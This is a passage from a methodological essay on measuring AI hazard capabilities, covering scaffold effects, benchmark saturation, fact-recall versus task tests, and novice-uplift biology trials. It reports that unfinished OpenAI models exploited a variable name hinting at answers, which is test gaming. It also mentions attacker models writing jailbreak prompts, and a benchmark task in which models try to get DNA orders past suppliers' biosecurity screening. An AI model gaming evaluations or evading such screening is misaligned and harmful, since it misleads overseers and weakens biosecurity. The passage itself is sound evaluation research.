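Part of the loss occurred because map-reduce split up multiple-choice questions and usually didn't include the answer options in the separate calls. On a sample of 200 questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. A tester who found a similar drop in a hazard score might attribute it to the model rather than to the scaffold's changes to the questions.

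Gringras also reports that scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Opposite effects on different models cancel in the scaffold figure, so it can understate how much scaffolds matter. The tests also consist of short questions that a model can answer without a scaffold, and none of them measures hazardous ability. The study is therefore weak evidence about how large scaffold effects are in long hacking or biology tasks, though it is good evidence against a universal correction.

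Coding tests, which do involve long tasks, support the same conclusion. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared pairs of scaffolds across pairs of models on a public leaderboard. In six of nine comparisons, the advantage of one scaffold over the other depended significantly on the model, so the paper rejects using a fixed correction for scaffolds. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one percentage point across four scaffolds, while other models' rates varied by up to 22.5 points.

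### An agentic hazard score against a single-turn index

Researchers often plot a hazard score from long agent tasks against a capability index built mostly from single questions. The scaffold, meaning the agent software around the model, then changes the hazard score but not the index, so its whole effect ends up in the residual.

In the invented panel of eight models, suppose that the model with index 6 gains 10 points because its scaffold suits it, while the model with index 8 loses 15 because its scaffold doesn't. The Spearman correlation falls only from 1.00 to 0.90. But the two models, which were both close to the regression line before, are now 11 points above it and 12.5 points below it, respectively. A reader would probably conclude that the model with index 6 specializes in hacking and that safety training worked on the model with index 8.

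Single questions also don't test some real abilities, such as keeping track of a plan for several hours. A model that is good at exams but poor at long tasks will fall below the line even in a perfect scaffold. This real difference in ability looks the same on the plot as a bad fit between model and scaffold.

One remedy is to build a second capability index from harmless agent tasks, run in the same scaffold as the hazard test. A scaffold that handicaps a model will then lower both of its scores, so the residual will be more trustworthy. However, this shared error can inflate the correlation. Reporting the correlation with each index makes sense because the single-turn index is less exposed to the scaffold, while the agentic index is closer to the skills that the hazard test requires.

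### A common scaffold or each developer's own

The argument for a common scaffold is that every model gets the same tools, memory and stopping rules, which is how ARC Prize defends its Standard harness. Without one, a developer's engineering counts as its model's ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a common scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Comparing its Claude Code score with the other models' common-scaffold scores would make a near tie look like a clear win.

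But giving every model the same software isn't necessarily fair. A scaffold may use a format for tool requests that appeared throughout the training of one developer's models but never in that of another's. PI, the only scaffold used with all ten models in the surveillance study, is also the one in which OpenAI's models refused most. Scaffolds also differ in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, with the first using 65 times as many input tokens. A fixed token budget would have put the first scaffold at a large disadvantage.

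A model doesn't reliably perform best with its developer's own scaffold. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Opus 5 got its highest score with Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 8 points higher with OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score with Codex.

As with token budgets, a common scaffold is the better default for measuring a correlation. It has faults, but they are the same for every model, and readers can look them up. To judge how dangerous one model is, the tester should try several scaffolds, including the developer's own, and rerun the highest-scoring one before relying on its score.

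### Running every model in every scaffold

A crossed design avoids having to pick one scaffold. The tester runs every model in every scaffold, several times each, and splits each score into parts:

$$y_{mhk} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhk}$$

Here *y* is the score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on run *k*, and μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α is a model's average minus μ, and the scaffold effect β is a scaffold's average minus μ. The interaction γ is the average for a model-scaffold pair minus the sum of μ, α and β, and ε is the variation between runs.

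For example, the four Terminal-Bench scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, each run in OpenHands and PI, average 49.2%. Claude's average is 5.6 points below that, and the OpenHands average is 4.0 points above it. If there were no interaction, these two effects would simply add, and Claude would score 49.2 − 5.6 + 4.0 = 47.6% in OpenHands. It scored 57.1%, so the interaction is +9.5 points, which is larger than either the model effect or the software effect.

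The interaction term shows whether the choice of scaffold can change a correlation with the general index *g*. For scaffold *h*, the slope of the regression line is:

$$\text{slope}_h = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\alpha)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\gamma_h)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

The scaffold effect β drops out because it shifts every model's score by the same amount. If the interaction between model and scaffold is zero, any scaffold used for all the models gives the same slope and ranking, apart from noise. If stronger models gain more from one scaffold than weaker models do, that scaffold gives a steeper slope.

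The apparent size of the interaction between models and scaffolds depends on which models are included. In the full Terminal-Bench table above, differences between models account for 88% of the variation, scaffolds for 2%, and interaction and noise together for 10%. Among the three strongest models alone, models account for 48%, scaffolds for 11%, and interaction and noise for 41%. With only one run per task, the interaction cannot be separated from noise here, and noise could explain up to about half of that 41%.

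Studies disagree about how much the scaffold matters relative to the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters as much as the model, or more, when comparable frontier models do long tasks. *MedicalHarness*, which repeated every run three times, attributes 58% of the variation to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between them and 18% to reruns. Its five models were fairly small, so it doesn't refute the claim about frontier models. It does suggest that a panel of models with a wide range of ability will keep most of its trend whichever scaffold the tester uses, but that the ranking of the top models is much less reliable.

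Measuring a scaffold's effect requires repeated runs, because scores can also change when the scaffold doesn't. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 26.7 points on 15 customer-service tasks. Rerunning one model and scaffold pair with nothing changed moved its score from 73.3% to 86.7%, which is half the largest change from switching scaffolds.

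Bhasin and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models in Codex, so it is unclear from their data whether Codex lowers refusals for every model or only for OpenAI's.

Running 25 models in four scaffolds costs about four times as much as running them in one, which is already expensive. A cheaper plan is to run all the models in one common scaffold and a subset in two or three others. The subset should include weak, middling and strong models from several developers, because a scaffold effect that grows with the capability index would not show up among the strongest models alone. If the subset's ranking and slope are the same in every scaffold, the common scaffold is probably adequate. If they differ, the researcher should report the correlation separately for each scaffold, since an average would hide the disagreement.

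## Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. A test also can't show which of two models is stronger if neither can answer any of its questions. Both problems remain even when the models have the same scaffold and budget and there are no refusals.

### Ceilings and floors

Once a model gets almost everything right on a test, further gains in ability hardly raise its score. Likewise, weak and middling models all score about zero on a test that is far too hard for them. The same model can be near the top of one test's range and the bottom of another's. In the benchmark data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Neither score reflects the gap in ECI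 between GPT-4, at 125.7, and weaker models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at 119.8, scored 91% on GSM8K, and Llama 3-8B, at 116.4, also scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME.

A benchmark's practical ceiling is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. If the answer key is wrong on 6% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly loses 6 points. If another 8% have two defensible answers, the model will match the key on about half of them and lose another 4 points, scoring about 90%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 language benchmarks, although their count also includes leaked questions and unstable set-ups. They cite OpenAI's finding that some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, have tests that reject working code.

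Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, so a model that knows 7% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 30%. Shortcuts such as always choosing the longest answer can raise this floor further. The floor is much lower on the Virology Capabilities Test, where each question lists four to ten statements and a model gets credit only for picking exactly the true ones. A random guess on that test succeeds at most about 6% of the time.

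### Eight models under a 60% ceiling

If the hazard test for the invented panel of eight models had a ceiling of 60%, the five weakest models would keep their scores of 30% to 58%. The other three, with true accuracies of 63%, 72% and 76%, would all score 60%.

The Pearson correlation falls only from 0.998 to 0.94 and the Spearman correlation from 1.00 to 0.98, because the weaker models still follow the trend. Among the top three, the correlation can't be calculated, because the formula divides by the spread of their scores, which is zero. A researcher could therefore report a very strong link between hazardous and general ability from a test that doesn't distinguish between the frontier models.

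Saturation also changes the residuals. The strongest model is 1.3 points below the regression line with the true scores and 5.8 points below it with the saturated scores, as if its developer had held back its hazardous ability. The fifth model, whose own score is unaffected, moves from 0.9 points above the line to 5.8 points above it.

In a real test, random error would scatter the three tied scores around 60% and produce a ranking that could change on the next run.

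*SimGuide* (2026), a study outside hazard research, measured how a ceiling weakens comparisons. It compared ways of describing a user's preferences to a planning agent, making the same five comparisons with each of three models. The benchmark could detect all five differences with Llama 3.3 70B, three with GPT-4o and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude, four of the six methods earned a perfect score on most tasks, so there was little room for one to beat another.

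### Telling saturation from stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit. A stagnated benchmark may start separating models again when a new kind of model appears.

They measure how tightly the top five models cluster. If *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ the fifth best and SE the standard error of the difference between them, the index is:

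$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when the gap is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Private test sets didn't seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 were private.

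The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so WMDP's 1,273 biology questions count as about 36. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

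### WMDP and LAB-Bench

In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biology tests in eight developers' safety reports. The three most common public tests were WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, a set of questions on research tasks such as finding errors in a laboratory protocol. They judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated by June 2025.

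Part of their data came from Lenni Justen, who tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks in 2025. Three of the eight, PubMedQA and the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP, showed signs of saturation. Over the same three years, the best score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold, so the models' knowledge of biology was still growing.

Scores on PubMedQA have plateaued well below 100%. A year after Justen's tests, the best of the three models that rarely refused in Okonkwo and colleagues' experiments scored 76.6%. The scores alone don't show whether the questions models still miss are faulty or just hard.

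Justen did not find the same plateau in LAB-Bench, where the best scores on the cloning and laboratory protocol questions had more than doubled. Ho and Berg had newer results, including those of Claude Opus 4, but the case that LAB-Bench is saturated is still weaker than the case for WMDP. LAB-Bench's difficulty also depends on the question format. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the protocol questions so that models have to write an answer instead of choosing one. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on them, while the 80th percentile of PhD scientists was 54%.

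For WMDP, Meta's tests of four open-weight models give recent scores with 95% margins of error:

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 |
| CWM | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 |

The top two models are tied on biology, and a rough comparison with older models suggests that the trend has flattened. The WMDP biology score rose by about one point per point of ECI between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, but by only about half a point between GPT-4 and Llama 4 Maverick. This comparison is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues tested the older models while Meta tested Maverick, and Maverick may be weak at biology for its general capability. Scores on the chemistry questions differ more across the four models, but 408 questions are too few to rank the top two reliably.

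Saturation also limits how well WMDP can measure the effect of data filtering. gpt-oss-120b was trained on filtered data but matches the best score in the table, so the filter evidently left most of the knowledge that WMDP tests intact. But if the practical ceiling is about 88%, an unfiltered version could have scored at most 2 points higher on WMDP, even if it would do far better on harder tests.

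Researchers keep using WMDP partly because it has scores for so many models. Ho and Berg note that, apart from saturated public benchmarks, one developer's model rarely has a score on another developer's test. The tests with scores for the most models are therefore the least informative about the strongest ones.

### Hazard tests that still separate models

A model can outscore human experts on a benchmark and still have room to improve. According to Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, GPT-4o matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 called the test saturated because a model had passed the expert baseline. The best score at the time was 43.8%, so if that were the ceiling, over half the questions would have to be faulty, which Ho and Berg thought implausible. Later scores proved them right,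 with Astra reaching 55.8% in September 2026, more than double the experts' average of 22.1%.

Individual questions can also reach a ceiling, so a benchmark with a high average score can still contain useful hard questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each question from many models' answers. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but recent gains were concentrated in a remaining group of difficult ones.

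The next table compares successive OpenAI models. The first three biology results come from SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| World Class Bio | GPT-5.5, about 59% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 68% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | GPT-5.5 checkpoint, 56.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 60% |
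| Virology Capabilities Test | GPT-5.5 checkpoint, 52.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 54% |
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 100% |
| ExploitGym (the same skill) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% |
| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell assemble | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.529 | GPT-6 Astra, 0.528 |

World Class Bio and ExploitGym look the most useful, because their scores are far from both ends of the scale and still differ between model generations. But World Class Bio has only 96 questions, so its nine-point gain amounts to about nine questions. The gain on the virology test is about six questions out of 322.

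ExploitBench separated Sol from Astra, but it can't separate Astra from a stronger successor. Models may also have seen some of the older flaws it uses in training, so OpenAI built another version from flaws found between June and August 2026.

Scores on the virus-shell test have stagnated at 0.53 for both models. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and measured results, so the maximum is 1. Scores were near the floor on another OpenAI test, which asks the model to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0%. OpenAI is retiring that test, partly because some unfinished models had found that a variable's name hinted at the number of correct answers.

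OpenAI says two more of its biology tests may be saturated, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On a 60-question test of practical know-how, Astra scored 63.3%. The 90% figure is an upper bound that counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes. Frequent refusals therefore push the upper bound towards the ceiling, whatever the model knows. On TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about failed experiments, the same rule raises Astra's score from 48.4% to 63.5%. For 63.5% to be the ceiling, more than a third of the questions would have to be faulty, despite independent expert review.

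### When only one axis is saturated

The trend can bend even if the relationship between hazardous and general ability stays the same. The invented panel below has a hazard test whose scores can't exceed 60%, general benchmarks that can't measure beyond an index of 6, or both.

| What is saturated | Slope | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.7 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Hazard test | 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
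| General index | 8.2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Both | 6.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If the hazard test saturates first, the curve flattens at the top, and a reader may conclude that frontier models are becoming safer relative to their general capability. This can happen when researchers plot WMDP against ECI, which has no fixed maximum. If the general benchmarks saturate first, the top three models share one index value while their hazard scores range from 63% to 76%, which looks like a sudden acceleration in dangerous ability. This could happen when researchers plot a difficult virology test against MMLU.

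When both tests saturate at the same models, the top three models are tied on each test and share a single point on the plot. The Spearman correlation returns to 1.00 because their tied ranks on one test match their tied ranks on the other.

### Three statistical remedies

A logit scale stretches the differences near the ends of a test. For a score *p* on a test with floor *f* and ceiling *c*, the transformed score is:

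$$\ln\frac{p-f}{c-p}$$

The logit transformation assumes that the researcher knows the benchmark's ceiling. In Meta's results for WMDP biology, Maverick leads Qwen3-Coder by 3.2 points, and Qwen3-Coder leads CWM by 5.1. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the transformed gaps are 0.26 and 0.36. With a ceiling of 88%, they are 1.15 and 0.82, so Maverick's lead over Qwen3-Coder becomes the larger gap. The lower ceiling also amplifies noise, and the upper end of Maverick's margin of error, 88.2%, is above that ceiling and can't be transformed. The transformation also does not separate tied scores or change any ranks.

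Censored regression, which economists know as the Tobit model, treats a score at the ceiling as a lower bound. It assumes that each model has an unseen score *h*\* that follows a straight line, and that the test records the smaller of *h*\* and the ceiling:

$$h_i^* = \beta_0+\beta_1 g_i+\varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad h_i=\min(h_i^*,\,c)$$

The fitting procedure then finds the line that makes all the results most likely. It uses the exact scores of the models below the ceiling, but for the others it uses only the fact that they reached it. For the panel with a 60% ceiling, this gives a slope of 7.0, much closer to the true 6.7 than the ordinary estimate of 4.6. The fitted line predicts 79% for the strongest model, whose true accuracy is 76%.

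But this works only because the true trend continues in a straight line. If the top three models' true accuracies had been 60%, 61% and 62%, the recorded scores would be identical and the procedure would still predict 79%. The procedure also requires a sharp ceiling, but faulty questions and random error usually produce a gradual one. The researcher must then decide whether a model that scores 83% is at the ceiling or below it, and the slope depends on that decision. The same method can handle a floor by treating scores of zero as upper bounds.

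Joining tests of different difficulty does bring in new data. Epoch's method gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and predicts the score from them:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

On this curve, a small gain in capability raises a score of 92% only about 30% as much as it raises a score of 50%, and a score of 99% 4% as much. GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K therefore gives a poor estimate of the upper limit of its capability, but its 1% on the competition problems helps to estimate that limit.

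The method assumes that the tests measure one ability, and it requires some models to have taken both the easy and the hard test so that the two can be put on the same scale. Linking WMDP to the virology test this way would be risky if recalling facts and solving laboratory problems are partly separate abilities. The method also can't help with a model that has taken only the saturated test, because there are no results for that model on the harder questions.

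### Tests chosen because models fail them

Developers tend to replace a test once models do well on it, so the tests in use at any time are partly those that current models fail. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks, which test how safely a model handles difficult requests, after earlier tests became relatively saturated. It built the new ones around cases its existing models handled badly.

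Choosing questions that earlier models failed can create apparent progress. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, it will fail about 300. When a tester makes those 300 into a new test, the model's recorded score is 0%, but a second attempt, or a newer model with exactly the same ability, would score about 70%. Real models repeat their failures more often than this, so the effect is smaller, but it still lowers the scores of the models used to select the questions. If those are last year's models, a line drawn from their scores to those of this year's models will be too steep.

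OpenAI acknowledges a similar bias in its jailbreak test. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past OpenAI's older models, so the company expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse fewer of them than Astra did.

Running the older models again removes the part of this error that comes from bad luck, but not the part that comes from selecting questions on which those particular models are consistently weak. Selecting the questions with models that won't appear in the correlation is safer. Testers should also give each new test to several older models before retiring the old test, because they need that overlap to put the two sets of scores on one scale.

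## Recalling facts and carrying out tasks

Putting two tests on one scale assumes that they measure the same ability. This is doubtful for hazard tests, because many of them measure recall of facts, while an attacker has to complete a task.

### From stored facts to live work

A model can answer a knowledge-recall item from stored facts, usually by choosing among options. WMDP consists of such items. In a troubleshooting question, the model is given a description of an experiment that has gone wrong and has to say what to change. This takes judgement as well as facts, but the model still gives a single reply. In a computer-based agent task, the model uses tools to produce something a tester can check, such as a working program or a DNA design. Physical laboratory work requires a person or a robot to handle liquids and keep cells alive. Its nearest equivalent in hacking is an attack on a live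 network.

Carrying out a task adds ways to fail beyond getting the facts wrong. A model may correctly describe how two pieces of DNA join but write a script that crashes, or it may write a good script for a user who then contaminates the sample. The 2024 correlation between WMDP scores and general capability covers only recall, and part of it may come from a question format that WMDP shares with the capability benchmarks.

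### Correlation through a shared format

Skill at multiple choice, such as following the answer format or ruling out implausible options, raises a model's score on both a biology hazard test and MMLU. This shared source of error may make the two scores correlate more strongly than the kinds of knowledge the tests are meant to measure.

Psychologists have the same problem when they measure two personality traits with the same kind of questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and discriminant validation by the multitrait-multimethod matrix*, proposed measuring every trait with several methods and comparing the correlations. Measures of the same trait should correlate even when the methods differ, and more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method.

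Applied to hazard tests, the two traits would be hazardous ability and general ability, and the two methods would be multiple choice and practical tasks. Suppose that the trait accounts for a share *a* of the variance in each score, the format for a share *m*, and random error for the rest. If the traits correlate at ρ and the format effects are independent of everything else, the expected correlations are:

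| Pair of tests | Correlation | With *a* = 0.60, *m* = 0.25, ρ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different formats | *a* | 0.60 |
| Different traits, same format | *a*ρ + *m* | 0.67 |
| Different traits, different formats | *a*ρ | 0.42 |

In this example, the multiple-choice hazard test correlates more strongly with a multiple-choice general test (0.67) than with a practical test of the same hazardous ability (0.60), so it fails Campbell and Fiske's second requirement. A researcher who had only the two multiple-choice tests could not tell that 0.25 of the 0.67 came from the format.

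The example is simplified. Stronger models probably also handle answer formats better, so some of the apparent format effect would be due to general ability. Still, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicts the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared subject does, which is a reason to expect some format effect. A full matrix would require a few dozen models with scores on all four kinds of test, but the published evidence comes in pieces from different panels.

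### Troubleshooting in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical work such as isolating viruses and growing tissue cultures. The questions are meant to test know-how that scientists seldom write down, and exclude overtly hazardous material.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. SecureBio reports that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, at 52.0%, beat every expert who took the test, although each expert may have answered only a subset of the questions. A partly right answer gets no credit, so the experts' average doesn't mean that they know only a fifth of their subject.

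Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench's protocol questions require a model to find errors that the test's makers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

Even so, the test covers only part of troubleshooting. Cai, who works on these tests at SecureBio, points out that it measures only single-turn conversations. The expert who wrote the question has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in the right terms. A beginner would have to do this before the model could help.

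Whether a model is tested alone or with a novice user seems to make a large difference. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that biology novices working with AI models scored 28% on the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Those model scores are higher than the 52.0% that SecureBio called its record in April 2026, so the set-ups must have differed. If the comparison is roughly right, the novices' scores reflected only about half of what the models could do on this test, and a hazard score for the model alone would overstate what a novice could get from it.

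### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could carry out tasks, not only answer questions. The models had three tasks to do on a computer. They had to design DNA fragments that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join together, get a DNA order past suppliers' checks for dangerous sequences, and write a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. Software scored the work, giving partial credit up to a maximum of 1. Each model ran every task ten times, and the scores exclude refused attempts.

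| Model | Fragment design | Passing order checks | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused at least half) | Refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused at least half) | Refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused at least half) | Refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused all | 0.73 |
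| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. For the order checks, only four models can support this claim, because the other four refused all or nearly all attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 only narrowly beat the median on those checks, scoring at the 54th percentile of the experts.

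The experts were biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of Python. Between 9 and 13 of them did each task, with up to five hours and $200 per task. But they had to solve the tasks in code, whereas a biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, and some of their errors were programming errors. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that the models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding. The comparison is good evidence that the models can do this work on a computer, but weaker evidence that they are better biologists than the experts.

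Task skill also doesn't look like a single ability. Across the eight models, scores on fragment design and the robot task correlate at −0.15. Without the three models that refused at least half of the fragment designs, the correlation is +0.21. Neither figure is reliable with so few models and standard errors as large as 0.14 on the robot task. But the scores in the table don't show the close agreement that researchers found between WMDP and other knowledge tests.

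A high troubleshooting score also doesn't guarantee the top score on tasks. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint set SecureBio's record on the virology test but did not get the best score on any ABC-Bench task. SecureBio's reviewers saw strong biological reasoning in its transcripts, along with simple mistakes such as wrong indentation in a script. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only other model to outscore every expert on the virology test, and it was at or near the top on all three tasks. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but these results suggest that the two abilities are related but not interchangeable.

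#### Three runs on a real robot

Liu and colleagues also checked the robot task in a laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, told it where the materials were and sent webcam pictures of the robot. If a script failed to compile, the assistant passed the error message back. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly.

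The model did better in the laboratory than it had in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that it hadn't always checked its scripts in the simulator, whereas the assistant in the laboratory made it revise each one until the errors were gone. A physical test can therefore be easier than a simulated one if it provides more feedback. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. Using a robot also avoids the need for most of the manual skill a person would require.

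### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of whether AI helps people do physical biology, a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Random assignment gave 76 of them access to the internet but no AI, and gave the other 77 access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

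The participants had five tasks, which model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, they used a harmless stand-in. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The models available to the participants had excellent benchmark scores. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Anyone who used that score to predict how much the models would help in the laboratory would have expected a very different result.

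AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which 68.8% of participants managed with it and 55.3% without it. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), but this was one of several comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value would normally indicate. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21. Those results aren't independent, since anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones.

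Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the data. They estimate that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

#### What the null result cannot exclude

So few people finished that the main comparison is sensitive to small changes. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet group's rate was 6.6%, the data are compatible with AI help lowering completion to about 2% or raising it to about 17%.

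Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The result is good evidence against the very large effect they had expected, but it can't rule out a doubling of the odds.

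The trial also can't show what stronger models would do. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best available evidence is a reanalysis of the original trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose a suitable method and the right pieces from a supplied set, which takes no manual skill.

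The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and later used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Since 12 people completed the task, the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 of 29 (41%) rather than 12 of 56 (21%). The people who chose correctly may have been the most capable, so the other 27 might not have done as well even with good advice.

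A computer-based test might have helped predict the trial's result, because the models often gave wrong advice on a step that a tester could have turned into an agent task. No such test could have predicted the result if hands-on skill had been the only obstacle. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and handle badly written prompts better. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, although people given good advice may still fail to complete the experiment.

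#### The same novices at a computer

AI seems to help much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

This figure can't be compared directly with the laboratory estimate of 1.4, because ratios depend on the starting point. When 55.3% of people can already grow cells without AI, the largest possible ratio is 1.8. The two studies also used different people and tasks, and may have used different models. The gap between the two figures is still too large to ignore, although its exact size is not very informative.

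Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI models might help less in the laboratory. Novices may be unable to spot a wrong answer or think of the next question, and they may not know how to get good answers from a model. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. People who used the models more didn't clearly do better at growing cells, though the estimate was imprecise.

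None of these results can go on a plot of hazard scores against general capability, because the trial gives no score for any one model. It compared two groups of people, and those with AI could switch between models whenever they liked. The trial is still useful as a check on what the hazard scores mean. When scores on question sets rise, what a beginner can do may rise much less.

### From hacking questions to a simulated network

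Hacking tests range from questions to tasks in much the same way. The cyber part of WMDP tests recall of facts, Cybench and InterCode consist of short challenges, and The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, requires a 32-step attack.

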